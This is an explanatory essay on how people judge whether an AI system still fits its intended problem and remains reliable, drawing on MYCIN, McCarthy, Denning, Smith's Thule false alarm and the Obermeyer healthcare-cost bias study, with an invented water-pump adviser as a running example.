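# Human checks on whether an AI system still fits its problem and is still reliable

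## What the two checks are and what they check

Developers build an AI system to answer one kind of question about one kind of case, and they test it under a limited range of conditions. Once the system is in use, the question people need answered can change, and so can the conditions. The program usually keeps producing answers even then, so a person or group, called the human judge, has to keep making two checks from outside it. The judge checks whether the problem the developers had in mind is still the one at hand (the problem check) and whether the system is still working under conditions where people can count on its answers (the reliability check).

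### Expert systems and learning systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to cases in a narrow field. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, described it as meant to embody an expert's knowledge and abilities in some domain. One of the best known is MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Its builders, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the specialists' rules, mostly of the form: if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C. The inference engine chains the rules together. MYCIN mostly worked backwards, starting from a possible conclusion, finding the rules that led to it and asking the doctor for the facts those rules needed. It could identify 120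 organisms from a list fixed in advance. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, recommends the method for problems with a "closed world", where a bounded vocabulary covers whatever can come up.

A learning system is a program whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the spam filter as an example. People label each email in a collection as spam or not spam, and the label serves as the correct answer for that email. A training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels well, and the program then sorts emails that nobody has labelled. Large language models are also learning systems, but their labels come from the text itself, where the correct answer is the next word or word fragment. Because no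 specialist states the rules, there is no list of them to read to find out which cases the program can handle.

An invented example shows the difference. A water company looks after 600 electric pumps that move drinking water. When a pump isn't working properly, a dispatcher enters its readings (flow, intake pressure, motor current, vibration and bearing temperature) into a program called the pump adviser, which identifies the part most likely to be at fault. The dispatcher then decides which spare part to send. The company has built two versions of the adviser. The first is an expert system with 300 rules that engineers took down from two veteran fitters. One rule is that if flow, motor current and intake pressure have all dropped, there is evidence of a blocked intake. The second is a learning system, a model that developers fitted to 12,000 past repair records, each pairing the readings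 with what the fitter found on opening the pump.

### The problem definition

A problem definition states which cases a system handles, what it must output, what counts as a good result and what people use the output for. The pump adviser handles the company's drinking-water pumps and outputs the name of one part. A result is good if the name matches what the fitter finds, and the company accepts one wrong answer in ten. The dispatcher uses the name to load the van.

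Data scientists call settling such things problem formulation. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) describe it as turning an often vague concept into a variable that a given dataset can supply. They think the choice of label may matter more than any other decision in building a prediction algorithm. A label that the data predict well is a tempting choice. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what to predict, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance when they judged their own formulations.

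A problem formulation can easily omit the decision that the model's output will inform, since the model will run without it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists this omission among the sources of unfairness in deployed models. Yet that decision often determines what the output should be. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) give the example of child-welfare workers who screen incoming calls. The workers need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if the agency does nothing, but the agency's records show what happened after it had helped some families and not others. A model fitted to all the records will rate the children whom help protected as low-risk. Under suitable assumptions, fitting the model only to cases where nobody intervened corrects this.

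Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for such predictions. Without a hint, none of the six older models handled the problem correctly for child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23 percent of responses for child welfare, 2 percent for healthcare and 78 percent for an employment task. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, success rose to 99 or 100 percent. For the newer models, describing the intervention and what the predictions were for was nearly enough, so what had been missing was largely the fourth part of the problem definition.

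The European Commission makes a similar legal distinction between a system's objectives, which are internal to it, and its intended purpose, which is external. For example, a system can meet its objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents but fail its intended purpose of helping one department of a company do its work.

### The reliability envelope

The reliability envelope is the set of conditions under which a system's expected error stays within an agreed limit. "Conditions" here means anything that shapes the cases and the readings: the season, the sensors, the mix of patients, the habits of the people who type in the data. As a formula:

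envelope = { *c* : E*c*[ *L*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) ] ≤ *ε* }

Here *c* is a set of conditions, *x* a case, *f*(*x*) the system's output and *y* the right answer. *L* is the loss, the penalty for giving *f*(*x*) when the right answer is *y*. E*c* is the average over all the cases that would turn up under conditions *c*, and *ε* is the limit on the average loss. For the pump adviser, *L* is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of wrong answers, and *ε* is 0.1. If the adviser errs on 6 percent of faults in an ordinary winter and 30 percent in a drought, ordinary winters are inside the envelope and droughts are outside it.

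*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets the same kind of requirement for a model that sorts cases into two classes. It shows that with this 0-or-1 penalty, the expected error equals the model's probability of failure, which its worked example limits to 0.124. Nobody can compute the true expected error, because it is an average that includes cases that have not happened yet. Engineers estimate it from test cases, which they have to assume are representative.

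*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) gives an example of an envelope in engineering practice. Engineers cannot specify the expected output of a fitted model for each input, so they limit its average error instead. They take the envelope's input ranges from the helicopter's flight envelope and narrow them where data are thin or the model behaves poorly. The program marks each estimate as valid or invalid based only on whether the inputs lie within those ranges, so an estimate marked valid can still be wrong.

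*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) introduces a stricter notion, the "competence envelope". This is the region of operating conditions in which a system's predictions are reliable and its explanations are faithful to how it computes those predictions. In any direction, the region ends at the point where whichever guarantee fails first no longer holds. The reliability envelope is based only on error, so it is easier to measure but provides weaker assurance.

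The formula and the measurements mean little until someone has fixed the problem definition, which supplies the right answer *y*, the penalty *L* and the limit *ε*, and determines which cases *x* count. Suppose the water company keeps the same program but changes its standard of success, so that a result is good whenever the van carried whatever the fitter turned out to need. Vans stock common seals and bearings anyway, so many wrong names would do no harm, and the winter error would fall from 6 percent to 2. Even the drought may come inside the envelope if the fitters there mostly need no part. Or suppose the company wants the same program to identify the cause of each breakdown, such as the misaligned shaft rather than the bearing it wore out. The same answers might then be wrong half the time in every season, and the envelope would be empty.

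McCarthy reports that when doctors used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease. Its builders had also planned to test it on hospital wards but never did, so its error rate there is unknown.

### Checking an output and checking whether the system applies

The more common check is to look at one answer and ask whether it is right. For example, a radiologist might compare an AI-written report with the scan, or a fitter might open a pump to check an AI's diagnosis. These checks catch mistakes, but each covers only one case and assumes the problem was defined correctly.

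One wrong answer does not put a system outside its envelope, since the limit allows some errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that help aircraft land, distinguishes the conditions designers intended a model for from the images on which the model is correct. The paper puts failures on ordinary images in a separate category.

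Right answers under tested conditions also cannot, by themselves, show that a model will be right under untested ones. Shakhovska and colleagues construct two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input. That input is always zero in the test data, so every measure of accuracy or confidence taken from the test is identical for both models. When the input stops being zero in use, only one of them goes wrong. This proves that such pairs can exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not suggest that deployed models are typically like this.

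Both of those points concern reliability, but a system can also pass output checks while solving the wrong problem. The best-documented case comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that scores patients so that hospitals can offer extra care to the neediest. Its developers had used the next year's medical costs as the label for need. The scores held up well on costs: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predictions with labels would have found little to report. The researchers then compared the scores with records of illness. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The health system had been spending about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so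 scores that predicted costs accurately understated Black patients' need.

Doctors reviewed many of these cases, as the hospital asked them to consider each patient above the 55th percentile, but their review made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. That share was 19.2 percent, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same score bands. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of active chronic conditions in each band would have raised it to 26.9 percent. The manufacturer and the researchers had far more effect with a new label that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this label cut the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

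*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have cleared the cost model. That seems right if the evaluation only looks at cost. But an ordinary statistical comparison exposed the fault, and making it required someone to ask what the programme was for.

A system's accuracy can even improve while it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients needless radiotherapy. The centre treats only the patients a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who would have benefited now go without treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model separates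 short from long survivors better than before. Its predictions are fine for a doctor who wants to know who will live longest, but the centre needed to know whom treatment would help.

### Four situations for the pump adviser

The problem and the conditions can change separately. In both rows of the table, "the envelope" means the one the company measured against its original problem definition, because it has not yet measured one for a changed problem. All four events are invented.

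| | Conditions inside the envelope | Conditions outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Problem the same | On a wet day in March a pump loses flow. The adviser names a worn impeller, the van carries one, and the fitter finds the old one worn. | In a drought the reservoirs fall and pumps draw in air. Flow, current and intake pressure all drop, and the adviser names blocked intakes where nothing is blocked. |
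| Problem changed | Managers start using the named part to decide which job comes first. The names are as accurate as ever, but a worn seal on a hospital's only pump waits behind a broken bearing at a station with a spare. | The company takes over a sewage network and wants to know which pumps there will fail within a month. Neither version covers sewage pumps or makes forecasts. |

If the company compares the adviser's answers with the fitters' findings, the drought will appear as a rising share of errors. The comparison won't reveal the problem in the hospital pump case, because nine in ten answers are still right, so someone has to notice that managers are using the answers for a new purpose. During the drought, the company can set the adviser aside until the reservoirs refill, then use it again unchanged. More rules or repair records of the old kind won't help in the hospital case, where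 the company needs a system that ranks jobs by how many people lose water and how badly they need it.

Some events could go in either row, depending on how the problem definition is worded. Suppose the company buys variable-speed pumps. If the definition covers "all the company's pumps", the problem is the same and the conditions are new. If it lists pump models by name, the new pumps are a new problem. It helps to settle the wording before the pumps arrive.

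### Who might act as judge

The judge might be the system's user, a technical team that monitors the system, the organisation that deploys it, or a regulator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts human oversight into layers that roughly match these judges. In the real-time layer, people watch individual outputs and can override them. In the systemic layer, developers or safety staff watch behaviour across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold roles in more than one layer.

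The worked example is a tool that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a false alarm, which is an output check. A clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors, and a governance committee rules on whether the tool applies by restricting it to certain patient groups.

At the water company, the dispatcher may be the first to hear that a reservoir is low, but sees only one job at a time. The monitoring team sees the error rate climb, but may not know what managers do with the answers. Managers are best placed to make the problem check because they know what they use the adviser for, but they may not realise that they have changed anything. A regulator can compare companies and demand evidence, but usually well after the event. So none of them has everything the two checks require. Sharing the job also carries a risk. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system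 with two designated overseers and found that it could leave neither overseer taking responsibility.

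## The argument that a person must judge whether the system still applies

The case for having people judge whether a system still applies goes back to the early 1980s. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was then trying to explain how a program could match specialists in its own field and still give absurd advice on problems just outside it.

### McCarthy on MYCIN

McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided the doctor using it had some and understood the program's limits. His draft from a year earlier, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), makes the general claim that until programs acquire common sense, a person has to use theirs to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. He used "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge of events, objects and other people's aims that almost everyone has, and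 the ability to reason with it.

McCarthy began with MYCIN's ontology, the set of things the program can hold information about. It includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It barely includes patients, since MYCIN takes a patient's age and sex as input but never compares patients. In an earlier draft, *Expert Systems and Common Sense*, he added that nobody could tell MYCIN that two patients with the same symptoms came from one family, or that one had died after the recommended treatment, and ask what to do for the other. He marked that passage as written from memory and in need of checking, but it fits the published account of the ontology.

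These gaps limit the questions people can ask MYCIN. According to *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the 1984 paper, its rules go straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment will do. So a hospital can't ask when the patient will be ready to go home, and a doctor can't ask what will happen if she prescribes penicillin. The specialists who supplied the rules had thought about such effects, but only their conclusions went into the program.

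One of McCarthy's examples is cholera. If a doctor tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss first. MYCIN's builders designed it for meningitis and blood infections, so the case falls outside its problem definition and the advice isn't a mistake within its field. The trouble is that the program accepted the case and answered it like any other.

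Researchers came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who typed in the new name got the reply "unrecognized response". This didn't help the doctor treat the patient, but it did make clear that MYCIN couldn't help.

In a smaller example from the 1983 draft, MYCIN would accept amniotic fluid as the site of infection in a patient already entered as male. McCarthy thought this harmless, since the user presumably knows better, and was more interested in how the error could be fixed. A person only needs to be told that only pregnant women have amniotic fluid, whereas to correct MYCIN someone had to read part of the program, change some rules and add another.

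McCarthy called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect when a problem exceeds their limits. Brittleness has since come to mean the resulting sharp loss of performance just outside the design conditions, usually without warning.

McCarthy also asked specialists whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for use on their own microcomputers. Some said yes, if it could be kept up to date with new tests, theories, diagnoses and drugs. Others said it was far from usable outside experiments because it contained no information about its own limitations. McCarthy thought the answer partly depended on whether one trusts doctors to understand the documentation, and he suspected that programmers habitually take their users for idiots. The two groups were concerned about different faults. Updates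 would fix MYCIN's handling of Legionnaires' disease but not of cholera, because its vocabulary already included the cholera bacterium.

In the cholera case, McCarthy relied on the doctor to notice that the advice was incomplete and to look elsewhere for the rest. He again wrote "presumably" and offered no evidence.

### The fixed context

In *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems*, Denning (1988) explained why he expected that adding more rules would not solve the problem. He drew on *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's distinction between acting and describing. A skilled person mostly acts without deliberate thought, and begins to think about the task only when something interrupts it, which Winograd and Flores call a breakdown. The rules in an expert system are an observer's description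 of skilled action. Such a description leaves things out, and a designer who works from it can't see what is missing.

The water company's two veteran fitters, for example, may glance at the reservoir before they open a pump. If they do this without thinking, they won't have mentioned it to the engineers who wrote down their rules.

Flores added that people are committed to getting something done, which gives them a reason to deal with a breakdown, sometimes by seeing the problem in new terms. Denning concluded that an expert system operates in the context its designers chose and cannot reformulate it. Winograd compared such systems to bureaucracies.

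Denning considered two ways to overcome the blindness of expert systems. The first was to pool the rules of many successful systems so that they could combine in unexpected ways. He replied that combining known solutions doesn't cure the blindness, because it comes from the method of design. The second was a program that discovers its own blind spots and writes new rules. Denning objected that this assumes creative acts follow rules, which was the point in dispute. His objection leaves the question open, since his opponents could say that he was assuming the opposite.

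Some of a system's blindness comes from its designers. Denning distinguishes what people know they don't know, and have ways of finding out, from what they don't know they don't know and lack even the words to discuss. Nobody can write a procedure for the second kind. For example, a diagnostic program written before anyone understood the immune system would have had no category for immune diseases, and neither did doctors at the time. Researchers could later recognise the gap and explain the new phenomena, but the program stayed as it was.

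In a note called *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), McCarthy offered to defend the "rationalistic orientation" that Winograd and Flores attacked. He admitted that some of their examples were hard to handle with the logical methods AI researchers had used until then, but he expected better logic to deal with them.

Yet he soon described the limit much as Denning had. In *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic*, McCarthy (1989) recalls how researchers in the Second World War worked out the best way for aircraft to search for German submarines. Their model included where and when submarines were likely to surface and how far away a crew could detect one in different weather. If the Germans had started using decoys, the pilots would have noticed, but the researchers would have had to build a new model because the search strategy couldn't account for anything missing from the original. McCarthy wrote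 that going beyond a theory's assumptions depends on its user's common sense. Unlike the critics, he expected that a machine might one day supply that common sense.

### Do learning systems escape?

Denning had hopes for machines that learn, and gave the example of a robot that hits home runs. A designer who thinks in terms of problem-solving would have the robot calculate the paths of the ball and bat. Denning instead proposed a robot that swings, observes the results and builds up experience, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's description of batting.

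Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of rule-based AI, doubted that this was enough. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) discusses neural networks, the family of learning systems that includes today's language models. A useful network has to generalise, which means that once it has learned to give a certain output for some inputs, it gives the same output for new inputs of the same type. But there is more than one way to define the type, just as there is more than one way to continue a number sequence. After 2, 4, 8 most people would say 16, because each number is double the last, but 14 also works if the gaps grow by two. When a network gives an unexpected output, its designer will say that it failed to generalise. One could equally say that the network had been using a different definition of the type from the start, and that the new input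 revealed it.

They illustrate this with a story they call a legend. The army trains a network to tell photographs of woods with half-hidden tanks from photographs of the same woods without them. The network does well, even on photographs held back from training, but fails completely on a new batch. Someone then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network has learned to detect shadows. A legend isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a test on held-back examples can mislead, since those examples came from the same two days as the training photographs.

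The Dreyfuses also worried that a network has so many adjustable parameters that even tens of thousands of training cases don't determine them all. Two networks that start from different settings could then agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, which would leave little reason to trust either. This goes too far for ordinary cases. If two networks are each right on 95 percent of ordinary cases, they must agree on at least 90 percent, because their errors together can't cover more than 10 percent. But this accuracy doesn't guarantee that they will agree on cases outside the envelope.

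The Dreyfuses thought a network would share people's sense of what is similar only if it shared the brain's size, structure, initial connections and socialisation. But they accepted that networks might become expert in isolated fields such as chess.

*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, makes the argument about more recent networks. It traces many failures of AI to use in a context other than the one the designers trained it for. People share a background of things too obvious to state, it argues, so nobody can write that background down as rules. A network doesn't need written rules, but its connections stay fixed after training, and retraining is too slow to help in the moment. The network also can't detect improper use and warn the user.

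The column's main example is an American drone strike in August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to the column, an algorithm flagged a car as probably belonging to a suicide bomber. The operator had a doubt but almost no time to look into it, and the strike killed a family who were trying to leave. The column cites no source for the algorithm's role, so the case is weak evidence about AI. It is more useful for showing that someone who senses the context is wrong needs time to act.

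The inference that a machine cannot have knowledge nobody has stated is sound for expert systems but much weaker for language models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text whose writers took obvious things for granted and, in doing so, left traces of them throughout. The column also concluded that neural networks were unlikely to perform at the level of human experts, but in several fields they now do.

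### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A system works with a fixed representation. Before it runs, people have settled what it takes in, how it divides up the cases and what it can put out.
2. Nobody can settle whether that representation still fits the world by using only what is inside it.
3. So someone with access to facts outside the representation has to settle it.
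4. People have that access.

The conclusion is that a person must judge whether the system still applies.

MYCIN fits the first premise exactly. A language model fits it less well because it accepts any text, including a doctor's description of a new bacterium. In most products, though, the model's parameters and the channels through which it receives information stay fixed while it is in use. If the water company replaced the pump adviser with a language model but still sent it only the five readings, the model would have no more information about the reservoir than the 300 rules do.

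The main source for the second premise is *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a talk to physicians who campaigned against nuclear war. It opens with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The rising moon was reflecting the radar signals, which the designers hadn't predicted. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would probably not have helped. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model of the world, so if the model leaves out the moon, the program and the specification do too.

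Even a tiny specification can fail to capture what its author wanted. In another of Smith's examples, someone asks for a program that takes a number C and finds A and B such that A × B = C, then proves that the program meets this specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the author wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out the trivial answer. Simulations have a similar limit because they also run on the model, so they don't test whether the model fits the world.

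A system can still detect signs of a misfit from inside, such as MYCIN's "unrecognized response". The cholera case gave no such sign, because the doctor typed only words in the system's vocabulary, which had no terms for the facts that mattered. Systems that act can also get feedback. Smith mentions a robot arm whose sensors show whether its claws have closed on the wheel it was reaching for. The pump adviser could get similar feedback from the fitters' findings, but only after the repair and only about which part was at fault. Statistical monitors use signs like these, within limits that mathematicians have proved. So the premise holds if "settle" means settle for certain, but the signs are still useful evidence for the person judging.

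The third premise holds only where a mistake would matter, since a company can leave a film recommender unchecked without much harm. It also assumes that a person does the checking, but the earlier premises require only access to more facts, which a program might have.

Thule is good evidence for the fourth premise. The people who met to assess the threat could use anything they knew, including facts that no radar had supplied: international tension wasn't particularly high, the warning system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. They also had time to meet. Smith warned that we should be as uneasy about a person who must decide within a few seconds as about a computer that does, and suggested using treaty negotiations to find ways of slowing weapons systems down. Whether people in ordinary jobs use their wider knowledge once a machine has given them an answer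 is a question for experiments.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a person can judge whether the system still applies. To show that a person must, the argument needs a stronger fourth premise, that people have the access and nothing else available does. Hardly anyone would have disputed this stronger premise in 1984.

### A second program as judge

The water company could write a program that reads reservoir levels and switches the pump adviser off in a drought. For droughts, this would probably work better than relying on a busy dispatcher. But the second program also has a reliability envelope. Its programmers planned for droughts but may have overlooked a burst main, which can also let air into the pipes. A third program could monitor the second, and a fourth the third, but each would work only under certain conditions.

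A person also works reliably only under certain conditions, so the chain does not stop when it reaches one. Smith insists that all reasoning, human or mechanical, uses partial models, so no reasoner is guaranteed to be right. The objection that a second program might fail applies to the dispatcher too.

A better reason for adding a person is that people may fail on different occasions. Let *m*₁ be the share of departures from the envelope that the second program misses, and *m*₂ the share of those missed cases that the dispatcher misses too. Then

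share that nobody notices = *m*₁ × *m*₂

Suppose the adviser leaves its envelope 100 times and the second program catches 80 of them. If the dispatcher catches 80 percent of the remaining 20, 4 go unnoticed. But if she looks at the same data and makes the same assumptions as the program's authors, she may miss all 20. Her value as a judge depends on *m*₂, as would the value of another program that drew on different information.

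An audience member at McCarthy's talk made a rough version of this point, in an exchange recorded in *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of the 1984 paper. The questioner said that for the patient to be safe, at least two of the three parties (the program, the physician and the patient) must have common sense. McCarthy answered that with MYCIN the physician was there to supply it, and that it wasn't clear whether the program needed it too.

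Smith's other reason for having a person in the chain is responsibility. Instructions never cover everything, so armies expect soldiers to judge whether an order fits the situation, and a court martial can punish a soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians. Smith argued that nobody in 1985 had any idea how to build a responsible machine, not that one was impossible in principle. He also says that a responsible judge can still be wrong, so responsibility does not lower *m*₂.

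### McCarthy's condition and the models of 2026

McCarthy meant the human judge to be temporary. His claim in the 1983 draft applies "until" programs have general common sense, which he spent his career trying to give them. In *From Here to Human-Level AI* (2007), he complained that people had mistakenly redefined AI by leaving to humans parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do. He wrote that existing programs dealt with bounded situations, in which a person decides beforehand what to take into account, while a human-level program would have to determine for itself what was relevant.

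His example is an exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer compares the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A student might instead drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. No one could list in advance all the knowledge a marker might need.

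The general-purpose language models of 2026 can mark answers like these and handle the cases that MYCIN could not. For cholera, they recommend replacing fluids first. They can take account of a death in the family or a newly discovered bacterium if someone mentions it, and their answers reflect the fact that men have no amniotic fluid. These models largely meet McCarthy's condition for the gaps he listed.

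That weakens the argument but does not refute it. A model can use only the context it receives, and often nobody thinks to supply it. The newer models in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare test went wrong largely for this reason. Much of the information needed for the problem check, such as a manager's new use for an old output, may exist only in conversations that no model can access. Many systems in use are also still narrow, like the two pump advisers, and McCarthy's argument applies to such systems almost unchanged.

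A company could give a model much of the information it lacks by connecting it to the company's email, reservoir data and repair schedules. The model might then have more of the relevant facts than any dispatcher or manager. If so, the stronger version of the fourth premise would be false for that company, and it would have to measure whether the model or its staff were better judges. Someone would also have to check the model's reliability as a judge by deciding whether those measurements were good enough to act on.

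### Relying on a system that nobody can follow

A person judging an AI system rarely understands how it reached its answer. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the facts about it that matter for deciding whether to believe its result. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that such a person can still have good reason to believe the result. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant contexts. The person also needs reasons to think the process is reliable, which can come from four sources: verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

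This helps the person judging the system, since most of that evidence lies outside the program. But it raises the Dreyfuses' question again, because a record of success supports relying on a system today only if today's cases are of the same kind as those in the record. Nine winters of good results are poor evidence of how a system will perform in a drought, and someone has to recognise that the company now faces a drought.

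Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, keep the theory's basic idea but object to attributing reliability to the computer alone. If a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take it as beyond doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The novice's way of forming beliefs is then unreliable and the other person's is reliable, although both start from the same output. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the whole process leading to a particular person's belief has to be reliable.

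Schmidt and Blatt's extended example is a rescue robot, now in development, that could map radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it can mislead where the contamination isn't solid, and it doesn't show alpha or beta rays that overlap with gamma rays. A police officer who understands this can rely on the map in some rooms and distrust it in others. McCarthy required much the same judgment of doctors who used MYCIN, but he presumed they would manage. Schmidt and Blatt want the officer to be trained and independent certifiers to assess the robot and its user together. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which sets out the system's main parts, the crucial design choices and the problems its developers foresee in particular uses.

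A single user seldom knows enough, which is a weakness in the older argument. Certifiers would help with this, but they can only consider the uses they think of, so the officer at the laboratory door still has to decide whether the certificate covers this room.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, also assess person and system together, on behalf of third parties such as patients who have to decide whether to accept the result. One of their indicators is complementarity. A team achieves it on a set of cases when

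*L*(team) < min{ *L*(human), *L*(AI) }

where each *L* is the measured error on those cases. If the pump adviser alone is wrong on 10 percent of faults, the dispatcher alone on 25 percent and the two together on 7 percent, they have achieved it. That would be some evidence for the fourth premise, because the dispatcher must be adding something the adviser lacks. Teams don't achieve it dependably, as a review of more than 100 studies that they cite found.

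A team can be reliable without showing complementarity, since nobody can improve on a system that makes no errors. A team that shows it may still be unreliable, because two poor judges can do slightly better together than either does alone. The comparison also takes the task as given, so it can't reveal that the task is the wrong one. Ferrario and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the task is well defined and whether its target is appropriate or only a poorly chosen stand-in. These questions, which they leave to the standards of the field concerned, are very close to the problem check.

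### Knowing better and being entitled to decide

People who defend human judgement often treat two conclusions as one. The first is that people know better than the system whether the problem has changed, and the second is that people are entitled to decide what the problem is. The four premises are about access to facts, so they support at most the first conclusion.

Smith comes close to raising the second when he asks whose intention a correct program has to satisfy. In his example, the public wants peace, which the president takes to mean a strong defence and the defence department takes to mean nuclear weapons. The requests pass down through weapons designers, computer companies and engineers to a technician, who writes a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. The program may do exactly what the technician meant, but nobody could work out whose aims the system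 ought to serve by learning more about radar or the moon.

The water company faces the same question when managers start using the named part to decide which job comes first. Noticing that the use has changed takes knowledge. Whether a hospital should then come before a street of 400 homes is a choice for the people who must answer for it or live with the result, even if someone else is better informed. Similarly, a patient decides whether to have an operation, although the surgeon knows far more about what it will do.

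The objections to the argument bear on the two conclusions very differently.

| Objection | "People know better whether the problem has changed" | "People are entitled to decide what the problem is" |
|---|---|---|
| A second program can do the checking | Weaker wherever the program has information that people lack or overlook | Unaffected. The program can report a change, but someone has to choose the response |
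| People have blind spots too | Weaker, above all where they share the designers' assumptions or have only seconds to decide | Mostly unaffected. Blind spots are a reason to inform people and to let others challenge them |
| General-purpose models now handle context | Possibly false for a model with wide access to an organisation's affairs | Unaffected, for the same reason that the surgeon's knowledge doesn't settle the patient's choice |
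| A good track record is enough | Less important while the cases stay of the same kind | Unaffected. The record counts successes by a standard that someone chose |

The second conclusion therefore holds up better than the first as AI improves, but it needs its own defence, which the literature on context hardly gives. It also leaves open which people are entitled to decide, and those who are entitled won't necessarily be observant.

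Setting a limit for errors involves the same kind of choice. Schmidt and Blatt argue that how often a process must be right before it counts as reliable depends on how serious a mistake would be. In a standard philosophical example they borrow, you drive past your bank on Friday, see a long queue and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would cost you a small fine, it seems fair to say you know that the bank will be open tomorrow. If a delay would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know until you have checked the opening hours, though your evidence is the same in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect knowledge or only what it is sensible to do. Either way, measurement alone can't determine the limit *ε* in the definition of the reliability envelope. If the water company tightened its limit to 2 percent for pumps that serve hospitals, even an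 ordinary winter would fall outside the envelope for those pumps, because the adviser's error rate in winter is 6 percent. This would happen without any change in the program or the weather.

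## How rule-based and learning systems leave their reliability envelope

If the program, the problem definition and the error limit stay the same, the error rate can rise only because something outside the program has changed. Either the mix of cases changes, or familiar-looking cases come to have different right answers. The program's behavior after such a change depends on how people built it.

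### Rules that run out and rules that misfire

The water company's rule about blocked intakes works well in October, when leaves clog the screen in front of a pump, causing flow, motor current and intake pressure to drop. In the drought, a low reservoir can lower the same readings by the same amounts, so the program again reports a blocked intake, but the fitter finds a clean screen. Even if a fitter had mentioned the reservoir level, the engineers couldn't have added it to the rule, because the program has no term for it.

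A rule can also misfire when the program has the relevant fact. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues retell a possibly apocryphal story about a program that deduced from laboratory results that a male patient was pregnant. The program had no rule that only women become pregnant, and without such a rule, recording a patient's sex doesn't help. Similarly, the pump adviser might have a rule that infers a worn bearing from high motor current, because a stiff bearing makes the motor work harder. But when firefighters open several hydrants at once, flow surges and healthy motors draw more current too. The adviser would then wrongly infer a worn bearing, even though it receives the flow reading, because the fitters never thought to limit the rule to normal flow.

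A rule-based system can also receive a case that no rule covers. Suppose one rule diagnoses a bearing fault when vibration is above 7 millimetres a second, and another diagnoses an impeller fault when vibration is below 4 and flow is down. A pump that has lost flow and vibrates at 5.5 satisfies neither. If the program reports that it has reached no conclusion, the dispatcher knows to phone a fitter. But if the programmers added a catch-all rule that gives the most common fault, she sees an ordinary answer and has no reason to call.

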